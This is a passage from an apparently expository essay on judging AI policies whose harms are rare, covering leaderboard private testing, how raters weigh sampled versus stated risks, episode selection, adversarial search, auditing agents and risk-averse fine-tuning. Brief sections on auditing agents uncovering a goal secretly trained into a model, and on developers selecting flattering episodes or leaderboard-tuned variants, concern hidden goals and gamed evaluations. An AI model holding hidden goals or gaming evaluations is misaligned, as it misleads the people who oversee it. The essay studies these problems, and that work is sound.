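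On the question of luck alone, the operators have the stronger argument. The published intervals for the two copies imply a typical error of about 11 points each, so identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points by chance. But more votes reduce the errors, and votes cast after the model is chosen are not affected by the luck that got it chosen.

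The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that when the variants really differ, the top scorer is probably better by the voters' standards, and helping companies find it is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair defense as long as the company releases the model that people rated, but it wasn't clear that Meta had done so with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick model on the leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version to the site for separate rating.

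Private testing also gives companies more data on what voters ask and like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain with human voters.

The rules have since become stricter in some ways. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately, whereas Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score permanently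 and limit companies to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena also has a commercial interest in private testing. Its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a developer should disclose

Raters need to know n, but n alone isn't enough to estimate the model's own rate of harm. Suppose they find harm in 0.4% of outputs and know that each was the best of four. The model's rate is about 0.1% if the selector always ranks harmful outputs first, 0.4% if its scores don't depend on the harm, and 25% if it always ranks harmful outputs last. To narrow that 250-fold range, raters also need to know what the selector is and how it scores the harm in question.

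Even with both facts, working backward from selected outputs is unreliable, because a small error in the assumed quality of the selector can change the answer greatly. Showing raters a random output beside the chosen one avoids the calculation. The random outputs are direct evidence about the model, though limited by the size of the sample, and comparing them with the chosen outputs shows how much the selector adds. The developer has to pick the random output before anyone scores the batch, or at least without using the scores.

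How much weight each of the two outputs deserves depends on what users will receive. If the product always runs the same selector with the same n, the chosen output is the right one to rate. If some users will get single draws, through a cheaper version or direct access to the model, the random output reflects their risk. For a leaderboard, the equivalent disclosure is the number of variants the company tested, all their scores, and a separate score for the released model based only on votes cast after the company chose it.

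## Asking people to judge many samples or a stated risk

A developer can give raters more evidence about a policy than a single output provides by showing them many outputs for the same prompt or telling them how often the policy gives each kind of answer. Experiments suggest that people tend to give rare events too little weight after seeing samples and too much after reading the odds.

### One answer or ten

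For *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) recruited 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant read GPT-4's answers to one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance, in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color. The researchers told participants to imagine that they had asked the model the question ten times. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how humanlike the model seemed.

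The format had no statistically significant effect on any of the three. A study of 19 people could easily miss a real effect, and the team suspects that some participants didn't read all ten answers closely. Later papers have cited the study as evidence that a single answer encourages undue trust, but that evidence comes from the interviews, where reactions varied. One participant was inclined to trust a single answer, but concluded after seeing ten different ones that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew, and a third found them more humanlike.

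Many participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. This is risky, because a model can repeat the same mistake. One question was a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, though some of those go on to contradict themselves.

A clearer effect appeared among people who had no easy way to check the answers. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of pictures. For each picture, participants got one description, a list of nine, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Two members of the team then compared each flagged claim with the picture:

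| Format | Claims flagged per picture | Correct flags, in total | False alarms, in total | Rated reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Summary of nine | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

False alarms rose along with correct flags, but not as a share of the total. Leaving out complaints about opinions and a few irrelevant remarks, they made up 22% of flags with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the summary. Participants were therefore noticing real problems as well as becoming more suspicious. However, the team had chosen pictures that are difficult for AI models, so lower trust was the right response, and the study can't show whether people would still trust reliable descriptions. The nine descriptions also came from three different models, so some of the disagreements were between policies.

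People may not read ten answers even when they have them. For *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) interviewed five users of language models before designing a tool for comparing answers. One user said they would trust the model if its first three answers agreed, and would pick three at random if they had ten. If a policy fails on 10% of its answers, three random answers will all look fine 73% of the time.

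### Reading a set of outputs

Researchers who work with language models already sample repeatedly. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 of them, including ten PhD students. They often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, usually in a notebook or a plain text file. One had persuaded her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find unusual behavior. Another complained that an output from one model could have come from a different one, which makes it hard to tell whether changing the prompt had any effect. The interviewees wanted to know about typical outputs, the spread, and the outliers, which they considered especially important for safety, but long lists of outputs overwhelmed them.

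The team built GROVE, a tool that combines many outputs into one graph. Each output is a path from left to right through its words, and paths merge where outputs use the same or similar words. If most of a model's invented characters are called Elara, that name appears as one large label with many lines running through it.

Reif and colleagues then compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Participants played the part of game designers who were checking descriptions of monsters and places:

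| Task | Participants (number in the main comparison) | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 47 (36) | Graph | 0.12 |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 44 (26) | List | 0.057 |
| Answer questions about how two sets of 20 differ | 40 (40) | List | 0.10 |

These differences are modest on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct, but the pattern makes sense. Variety is a property of the whole set, which the graph shows at once. Questions about which names appear, or which prompt produced a given sentence, are easier to answer from a list. Most participants liked the idea of combining the two displays, but the team didn't test it.

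For rare harms, how the studies scored answers matters more than the differences in results. The two studies where the list did better took their correct answers from the outputs on the screen. They tested how well people read a sample, so a person could score perfectly without learning anything about outputs the sample missed. Reif and colleagues warn that even hundreds of outputs can miss rare modes or misrepresent the tail. Some of the graph's features would also make a rare harm harder to spot, because words that appear in few outputs get small labels and move toward the edges, and one of the controls fades them out.

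### Learning a risk by sampling or by reading

A parent who looks up the side effects of a childhood vaccine may read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever. The family doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and rarely seen such a fever. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to suggest that the two might disagree because the parent is deciding from a description and the doctor partly from experience.

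To compare the two, they gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could click each as often as they liked, with every click showing one random payoff. When they felt ready, they chose a button to play for real money. Three of the six problems show the pattern:

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
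|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |

In each case, students who had sampled chose as if the less likely outcome mattered less. They were more willing to risk the rare large loss, less interested in the rare large gain, and less worried about the 20% chance of getting nothing. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

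Much of the explanation is that people stop sampling early. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. Small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never and only about 323 will see it more than twice. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen too few losses took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. This reduces the influence of rare events because any given recent draw is unlikely to be one.

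The effect is far stronger for the gambling policy, which produces a disaster once in 1,000 answers. If 1,000 raters each read 20 of its answers, about 980 of them will see no disaster and prefer it to the steady policy. The other 20 or so will see one disaster in 20 answers and may conclude that the rate is 5%, which is 50 times too high. Hardly any of the raters get an accurate impression, but their 20,000 answers together give roughly the right rate, so a developer can learn much more by pooling what the raters saw than by counting their votes.

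*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between choices made after sampling outcomes and choices made after reading the odds, though the size of the gap depended on the type of problem. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly. When one option was safe and the other risky, as with the steady and gambling policies, there were signs that people weighted probabilities differently after sampling than after reading.

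Researchers disagree about what remains of the description-experience gap after correcting for small samples. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report two reanalyses and three new experiments in which the gap reversed once they had controlled for sampling biases. If they are right, people don't generally neglect rare events that they have seen in the correct proportion. The dispute makes little difference for a rater who reads 20 answers, because the rater can't give proper weight to a disaster that didn't appear in any of them.

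Telling raters the rate solves that problem but may cause them to overreact. According to prospect theory, the leading account of choices between described gambles, people act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are, which would explain why someone might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. A rater who reads that a policy gives a disastrous answer once in 1,000 times might reject it even if its benefits outweighed that risk. The rare outcomes in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, so its results are weak evidence of how people treat a stated risk of 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in a million. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk.

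### What chance of disaster would you accept?

A stated risk can also help to measure how bad an outcome is. Give the steady answer a value of 0 and the good answer a value of 1, and ask a rater to choose between the steady answer for certain and a gamble that usually gives the good answer but gives the disaster with probability p. If p is tiny, most people will take the gamble. The developer raises p until the rater can't decide. At that point the gamble is worth exactly as much as the steady answer. If the disaster is worth −L, then

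(1 − p) · 1 − p · L = 0

and therefore

L = (1 − p)/p

A rater who is indifferent to the gamble when the probability p of disaster is 1 in 11 values the disaster at −10. Indifference at 1 in 1,001 implies a value of −1,000, and indifference at 1 in 5,001 implies −5,000, the figure in the running example. A rater who refuses the gamble at every p violates continuity and has no finite L.

Like willingness to pay, this question measures severity, but the rater doesn't have to put a price on the harm. Unlike a set of grades, the scale has no upper limit. The developer can measure the real policy's failure rate separately and combine it with L.

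The answer depends on how people handle small stated probabilities. Suppose a rater considers the disaster 5,000 times as bad as the good answer is good, but reacts to small stated chances as if they were ten times larger. This rater will stop accepting the gamble when the stated chance of disaster reaches about 1 in 50,000, so the formula will give L as about 50,000. If the gambling policy fails once in 10,000 answers, its true value is 0.9999 − 0.5, or about +0.5, which beats the steady policy. With the inflated L, its calculated value is about −4.0, and the developer rejects it.

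Raters who learn the odds by drawing from the gamble can make the opposite error. A rater who gives the disaster a tenth of its proper weight will accept a 1 in 500 chance of it, which puts L at about 499. The original gambling policy, with its failure rate of 1 in 1,000, then appears to be worth +0.5 instead of −4.0. So the same opinion of the disaster can produce severity estimates that differ a hundredfold.

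Hertwig and colleagues' data also show a more basic problem. Among students who read the odds, 36% preferred an 80% chance of gaining 4 to a certain gain of 3. In another problem, 64% preferred a 20% chance of gaining 4 to a 25% chance of gaining 3. The second problem divides both chances in the first by four, which is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing. Independence, one of the four conditions behind expected value, requires that such a mixture leave the preference unchanged. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but psychologists have known of similar violations since the 1950s. If preferences shift with the probabilities in the question, L will partly depend on which probabilities the developer chose to ask about.

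Using an intermediate harm reduces the problem by avoiding very small probabilities. A rater might accept a 1 in 51 chance of a moderately harmful answer in exchange for the good one, which values the moderate harm at −50. The developer then asks what chance of the disaster, with the steady answer otherwise, would be as bad as the moderate harm for certain. If the rater says 1%, the disaster is worth −50/0.01, or −5,000. Neither question involves a chance below 1%. But the errors multiply, so if the rater treats each small probability as twice its size, the estimate comes out about four times too high. The developer can check the estimate by also asking the direct question, since a large disagreement would show that the rater's answers don't fit a single scale.

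Even a consistent rater may not be a reliable guide to real disasters. For the students in the experiment, the largest loss was worth 64 cents. Someone who accepts a 1 in 5,001 chance that a chatbot will give a stranger lethal advice is answering a much less familiar question than the students were, and won't bear the consequences.

### One response for everyone who might ask

Some questions about policies are easier to imagine than a gamble. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, recommends one for borderline requests. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to consider which response would be best for all of them, on the grounds that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

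The document's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the 1,000 people asking may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. The document concludes that it's probably fine to explain which chemicals not to mix and why. A request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home calls for more hesitation, because it is more clearly a request for something harmful.

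Some tasks, the passage continues, may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in a million, could use them to harm others. The document treats this as a matter of judgment, but the fractions have the same arithmetic as the lottery question. Suppose the answer is worth 1 to each well-meaning user and −H when someone misuses it, and a refusal is worth 0. If a fraction q of the senders would misuse the answer, refusing is better when

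H > (1 − q)/q

At a misuse rate of 1 in 1,000, refusing is the better policy only if the harm from one misuse is more than 999 times the benefit to one ordinary user. At 1 in a million, the harm must be more than 999,999 times the benefit. The document also says that unhelpful responses are never automatically safe. If refusals themselves do harm, both thresholds are higher.

Human raters could also be asked to imagine 1,000 people sending the same request. A rater who sees one request and one response normally pictures one user, often a well-meaning one. Asking about 1,000 senders prompts the rater to consider rare misuse without reading 1,000 conversations. It can also correct the opposite mistake of picturing a criminal and preferring a refusal that would insult nearly everyone who asked.

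The result depends on guesses about who sends the message. If the true share of misuse is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for H falls from 999 to 99. A developer can study real conversations to improve the guess, but often can't tell from the text what users intend.

The exercise also varies only the users and holds the response fixed, whereas a stochastic policy would draw a new response for each user. If 1,000 people send a message to which the gambling policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving its disastrous answer, the chance that at least one of them receives it is 63%. A rater who reads one good response and imagines 1,000 people receiving it will miss this risk. To include it, the developer would have to ask about 1,000 draws as well as 1,000 senders, and say how often a draw goes wrong.

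### Who picks the episodes

Showing many samples is impractical when each one is an agent's whole task, with hundreds of steps. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to summarize an agent's behavior in a few well-chosen episodes. An early method, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), picks them automatically. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes the method as selecting stretches of behavior that are informative or surprising according to the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of how much reward will follow each action.

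This method is least likely to pick the harms that training left out, which is a weakness if the purpose is to find harm. An agent that has learned to avoid collisions will have very different estimates for braking and accelerating near a wall, so a near miss can stand out. But if its reward never included the privacy of the people it films, its estimates won't change when it films someone, and nothing will mark that moment for the summary.

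Solomon and colleagues tested how much the choice of episodes affects people's verdicts. Their 280 participants corrected the moves of an agent that walked around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a different policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. One group got only a notice that the agent had changed. Three other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. What differed between these three groups was the board on which they watched the policies:

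- **Same board:** the one on which the participant had just corrected the agent.
- **Random board:** one drawn from a set of 18.
- **High-contrast board:** one on which the two policies' scores differed most.

When the new policy was worse on average across the 18 boards, people who saw the high-contrast board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the same board were correct 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The participant's corrections were most likely to have helped on the same board, so it made the change look better than it was overall. The same board was more useful for judging performance on that board alone. When the new policy did better there, 89.8% of the people who saw that board recognized the improvement, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the high-contrast board.

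Participants didn't seem to notice which display served them better. Average satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7 for the same-board display, 4.90 for the high-contrast one and 4.61 for the random one, differences that could easily be due to chance. The same-board display also scored highest on whether it had helped participants see the effect of their feedback. So a developer can't find out whether a summary is misleading by asking raters if they found it helpful.

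The high-contrast method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. To find the board with the largest difference, the team used the scoring formula that defined good play, which gave, for example, +4 for a blue ball and −3 for lava. Anyone with that formula can calculate which policy is better without asking people to judge. For open-ended tasks, the developer would have to use a reward model or another AI judge to choose episodes, and the comparison would also leave out any harm that the judge overlooks.

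Choosing by contrast can also lead a rater to reject an improvement. Suppose a new policy is better by 1 point on 17 boards and worse by 10 points on one other. It is better by about 0.4 points on average, but a rater shown only the highest-contrast board would see it lose badly. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the experiment, where high-contrast boards gave a slight advantage even for updates that were improvements. It would matter more with rare disasters. If the gambling policy's disaster happened only once in a million answers, the policy should win, but a rater shown only the highest-contrast episode would see the disaster and reject the policy.

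Whoever picks the episodes therefore strongly influences the verdict. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to favor routine successes, and may do so without intending to deceive, by testing the tasks the model was built for. A critic has a reason to show the worst recorded failure. An outside evaluator has less at stake, but usually must rely on the access and logs the developer provides.

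Some safeguards don't depend on trusting whoever chooses the episodes. The developer and the evaluator can agree on the selection rule before anyone runs the policy, and raters can see the rule along with the episodes. As with best-of-n, raters should also see some random draws. Each episode chosen for being extreme should come with an estimate of how often such episodes occur and the number of samples behind it. Raters may still give too much weight to a stated rate of 1 in a million, but without any rate they can't distinguish a failure that happens every day from one that took ten million attempts to find.

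## Searching for the worst outputs and training against them

A developer can search for a policy's worst episodes and ask a person whether each one is acceptable, instead of ranking policies. This question is often easier to answer than how bad an episode is. A rater may not know whether a lethal answer is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a good answer is good, but can still say that no product should give it. The more damage a single episode can do, the more a developer needs these judgments.

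### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behavior over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it matters. The developer can then train on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate rare ones. If users start sending a new kind of prompt and the model handles it badly, retraining will correct the problem before it does much harm.

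Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Suppose the constant is 1, k is 1,000 and T is 10 billion. If no decision can change the outcome by more than 1 point, the limit is 0.01 points per decision. The gambling policy's answers can differ by 5,001 points, which raises the limit to about 50 points per decision, and that is useless when a good answer is worth only 1. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for simple (convex) training problems, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks.

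Low-stakes systems can still do great harm. Christiano describes a world in which things deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand, and raters might approve every step. In that world, the main task is to make the ratings accurate. When the stakes are high, as with an agent that can delete a hospital's records, accurate ratings of typical episodes are not enough, because the first failure may be irreversible.

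### Judging what a search finds

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to make failures extremely rare in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Their system filtered AI-written story continuations, and a failure was any continuation in which a character was injured. People searched for injuries that the filter missed, partly with the help of software, and the team trained the filter on those examples, a process called adversarial training. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, but they could still find failures.

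AI systems now do much of the searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues train models to write prompts likely to produce a chosen behavior. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigates a model more freely, by chatting with it, analyzing its training data and examining its internal activations. In one test, the agent discovered a goal that researchers had trained into a model only 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

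A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and runs a search that finds such goals 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is still about 6%.

A search can also return more episodes than people can read. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is building a tool that turns a short description of a behavior into a detailed rubric. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, suggests having human experts judge whether such rubrics are valid. An AI judge can then apply the rubric to every transcript. Because people check only the rubric, an error in it affects every verdict. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior* requires first that a rubric be faithful to the intended concept.

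Language models usually give every possible answer some probability, so a rule that rejected any policy capable of an unacceptable answer would reject nearly all policies. Judging a policy therefore requires both a verdict on whether an episode is acceptable at all and the probability that the policy produces that episode.

According to its entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a described behavior from models with downloadable weights, and calculates a lower limit, called a propensity bound, on how often and how strongly the responses fit the description.

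For a single prompt, a simple inequality gives a lower limit of this kind. Suppose a second model q produces only harmful answers. Then

log P(harm) ≥ average of log( π(y | x) / q(y | x) ), with y drawn from q

Suppose a policy insults the user 0.02% of the time and gives dangerous advice 0.08% of the time, for a total harm rate of 0.1%. If q produces insults and dangerous advice equally often, the lower limit on that rate is 0.08%. If q produces only insults, the limit is 0.02%. Apart from sampling error, missing a harm can only make the limit too low. A high limit is therefore a good reason to reject a policy, but a low limit is no reason to approve it, because the search may have missed some harms.

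### Outputs that the policy never samples

Once a search has found unacceptable outputs, the developer wants the policy to stop producing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow to do this when the outputs are rare. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

where b is a baseline, usually the average score, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. An output that scores below b becomes less likely, but only if it appears in the batch. Otherwise, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out, its probability falls only if other outputs gain probability, since the total must be one, or if the model generalizes from similar outputs that did appear.

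In the simplest case, a policy has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each output, and the average push on that logit is π(y) × (r(y) − average score). If outputs are scored at their true values, the push on the gambling policy's disaster is 0.001 × (−5,000 + 4), or about −5. In batches of 128 answers, all of that push comes from the 12% of batches that contain a disaster. If training lowers the rate to one in a million, the average push falls to −0.005 and only about one batch in 7,800 contains a disaster, so progress slows just as the harm becomes too rare for raters to notice.

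Some algorithms further weaken the training signal against disastrous outputs. GRPO standardizes scores within a group of outputs, so a disastrous answer grouped with seven equally good ones gets a score of −√7, or about −2.6, whether its raw score was −5 or −5,000.

A language model uses the same parameters to determine the probability of every answer, so an update against mildly dangerous advice may also suppress lethal advice that the policy has never sampled. This surely happens to some extent, because safety-trained models refuse many requests that they never saw in training. But the suppression is far from complete. In Angell and colleagues' 10,000-sample tests, models gave harmful answers to between 18% and 99.5% of requests, depending on the model.

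Zhao and colleagues observed the slowdown in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, an old and tiny language model, to complete a single prompt with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word on their list of bad words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress.

### A limit on average cost

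One way to give harm more influence on training is to separate it from helpfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this in four steps:

1. Crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model C learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels.
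4. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward while limiting the cost.

The safety labels, which record whether each answer is acceptable, give the cost scale a meaningful zero that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. Besides the usual loss on comparisons of which answer is worse, the cost model minimizes −log σ(s · C), where σ is the logistic function, C is the answer's cost, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Harmful answers therefore tend to get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

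Dai and colleagues first write the limit as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the policy can give. This is worst-case judgment turned into a training goal. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it, they replace it with a limit on the average:

E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

A larger d sets a stricter limit on harmful answers. If every harmful answer scored +1 and every harmless one −1, d = 0 would allow up to half the answers to be harmful, and d = 0.9 would allow up to 5%.

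To enforce the limit, they look for

min over π of [ max over λ ≥ 0 of ( −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d) ) ]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the average harm score is over the limit and falls when the policy meets the limit. The team also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable λ.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds and, from the second round on, added prompts from people who had deliberately looked for failures. On the test prompts, many of them designed to invite harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Crowdworkers were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, with agreement of 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when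 they gave one overall preference.

Under a limit on average cost, many safe answers can offset a catastrophic one. If the gambling policy's good answer has a cost of −1 and the cost model assigns +7 to the disaster, the average cost is −0.992 and the policy passes easily with d = 0. If the disaster's cost were +5,000, the average would be about +4.0 and the policy would fail.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that modify the recipe. One requires high statistical confidence in meeting a safety limit, and the other reaches the constrained goal through supervised learning. The paper proposes a third, which leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

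### Training on the worst fraction

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object to average limits because good outputs can offset bad ones. They aim instead at conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result within the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a score Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · E[ max(0, η − Z) ] ]

The best threshold η separates the worst fraction from the rest, and the second term is the average shortfall below η within that fraction.

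Training starts with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each round, the policy completes a batch of prompts and an existing reward model scores the results. Early updates use the whole batch, because a policy trained only on failures would learn little about success. Later updates use only the lowest-scoring outputs, and their share of the batch shrinks steadily to the fraction α. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, the last rounds would use the 20 worst outputs.

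They tested the method on GPT-2 with prompts taken from negative movie reviews or toxic comments. The scores below are averages for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better:

| Test | Original model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, positive sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, low toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, low toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

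The movie result varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. GPT-J, a larger model, also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11, but this result comes from a single run.

These scores measure how the policy handles difficult prompts, not how bad its rarest answers to a single prompt are. The training procedure doesn't separate the two either, because the worst outputs in a batch mostly come from the worst prompts. Selecting from a batch also doesn't help with disastrous outputs that the batch doesn't contain.

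In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Their policy also takes α as an input, so a hospital and a fiction writer could use the same model with different degrees of caution. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. The update raises the threshold by 1 unit when an output scores above it and lowers it by 1/α − 1 units when an output scores below it. At α = 0.1, the steps are 1 unit up and 9 units down, which balance when a tenth of outputs score below the threshold. The policy gets the same credit for every output above the threshold and loses 1/α points of credit for each point an output falls below it.

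The team trained a single adjustable policy on five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it on the levels between them. On a harmfulness test with a 70-million-parameter model, this policy scored 8.54 on its worst 20% of answers. A policy trained only for that level scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57. On this test, training for the very worst answers lowered scores on a broader set only slightly. The policy trained for the worst 10% scored 9.14 on its worst 80%, compared with 9.21 for a policy trained only for that level.

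The training and the main evaluation both relied on automatic scores, though an independent AI judge ranked the methods similarly. The smallest tail used in training was the worst 10% of answers, which is far from the one-in-a-thousand failures that make tail training attractive. A developer would need to sample thousands of answers to each prompt to observe failures that rare.

### The gambling policy at the worst 1%

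The worst 1% of the gambling policy's answers contains all its disasters, which are 0.1% of the total, and 0.9% of good answers. With true values, its CVaR is

0.1 × (−5,000) + 0.9 × 1 = −499.1

A looser definition averages everything at or below the 1% cut-off. Here all the good answers tie at the cut-off, so they would be included and the result would be the ordinary average of −4.0. The formula with η avoids this problem.

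Both results favor the steady policy, which scores 0 at every α. But a reward model trained on comparisons might score the disaster at only −7, since its scores level off once raters almost always reject an answer. The gambling policy's CVaR is then 0.1 × (−7) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.2, which is higher than the steady policy's 0.

| Fraction of worst answers | CVaR with true values | CVaR with the disaster scored −7 |
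|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | −4.0 | +0.992 |
| 1% | −499 | +0.2 |
| 0.8% | −624 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −5,000 | −7 |

A tail objective does not correct a wrong scale. With the fitted scores, it rejects the gambling policy only if the developer happens to choose a tail fraction below 0.8%, and that threshold depends on the disaster's rate and its mistaken score. Suppose the disaster happens once in a million answers and has a true value of −5 million, so the policy's true average is again about −4.0. If the reward model still scores the disaster at −7, the fraction has to be below 0.0008% to reject the policy.

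### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Choosing a single fraction is awkward. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing costs across the whole distribution instead. They use first-order stochastic dominance, under which one policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if, for every cost level, the first policy is no more likely to exceed it. A policy that lowered the average cost by making typical answers safer and the worst ones more dangerous would fail this test.

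Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that 99% of a policy's outputs cost no more than Q(0.99). The method maximizes reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

where Q₀ belongs to the reference policy and Q to the policy in training. The integral adds up the improvements over the reference, and the weights w(q) say which parts of the distribution matter. Equal weights emphasize the average. Putting all the weight on the most costly 1% targets the CVaR for that fraction. In training, the algorithm estimates the quantiles from sampled answers and, as in Safe RLHF, adjusts a multiplier to enforce the limit.

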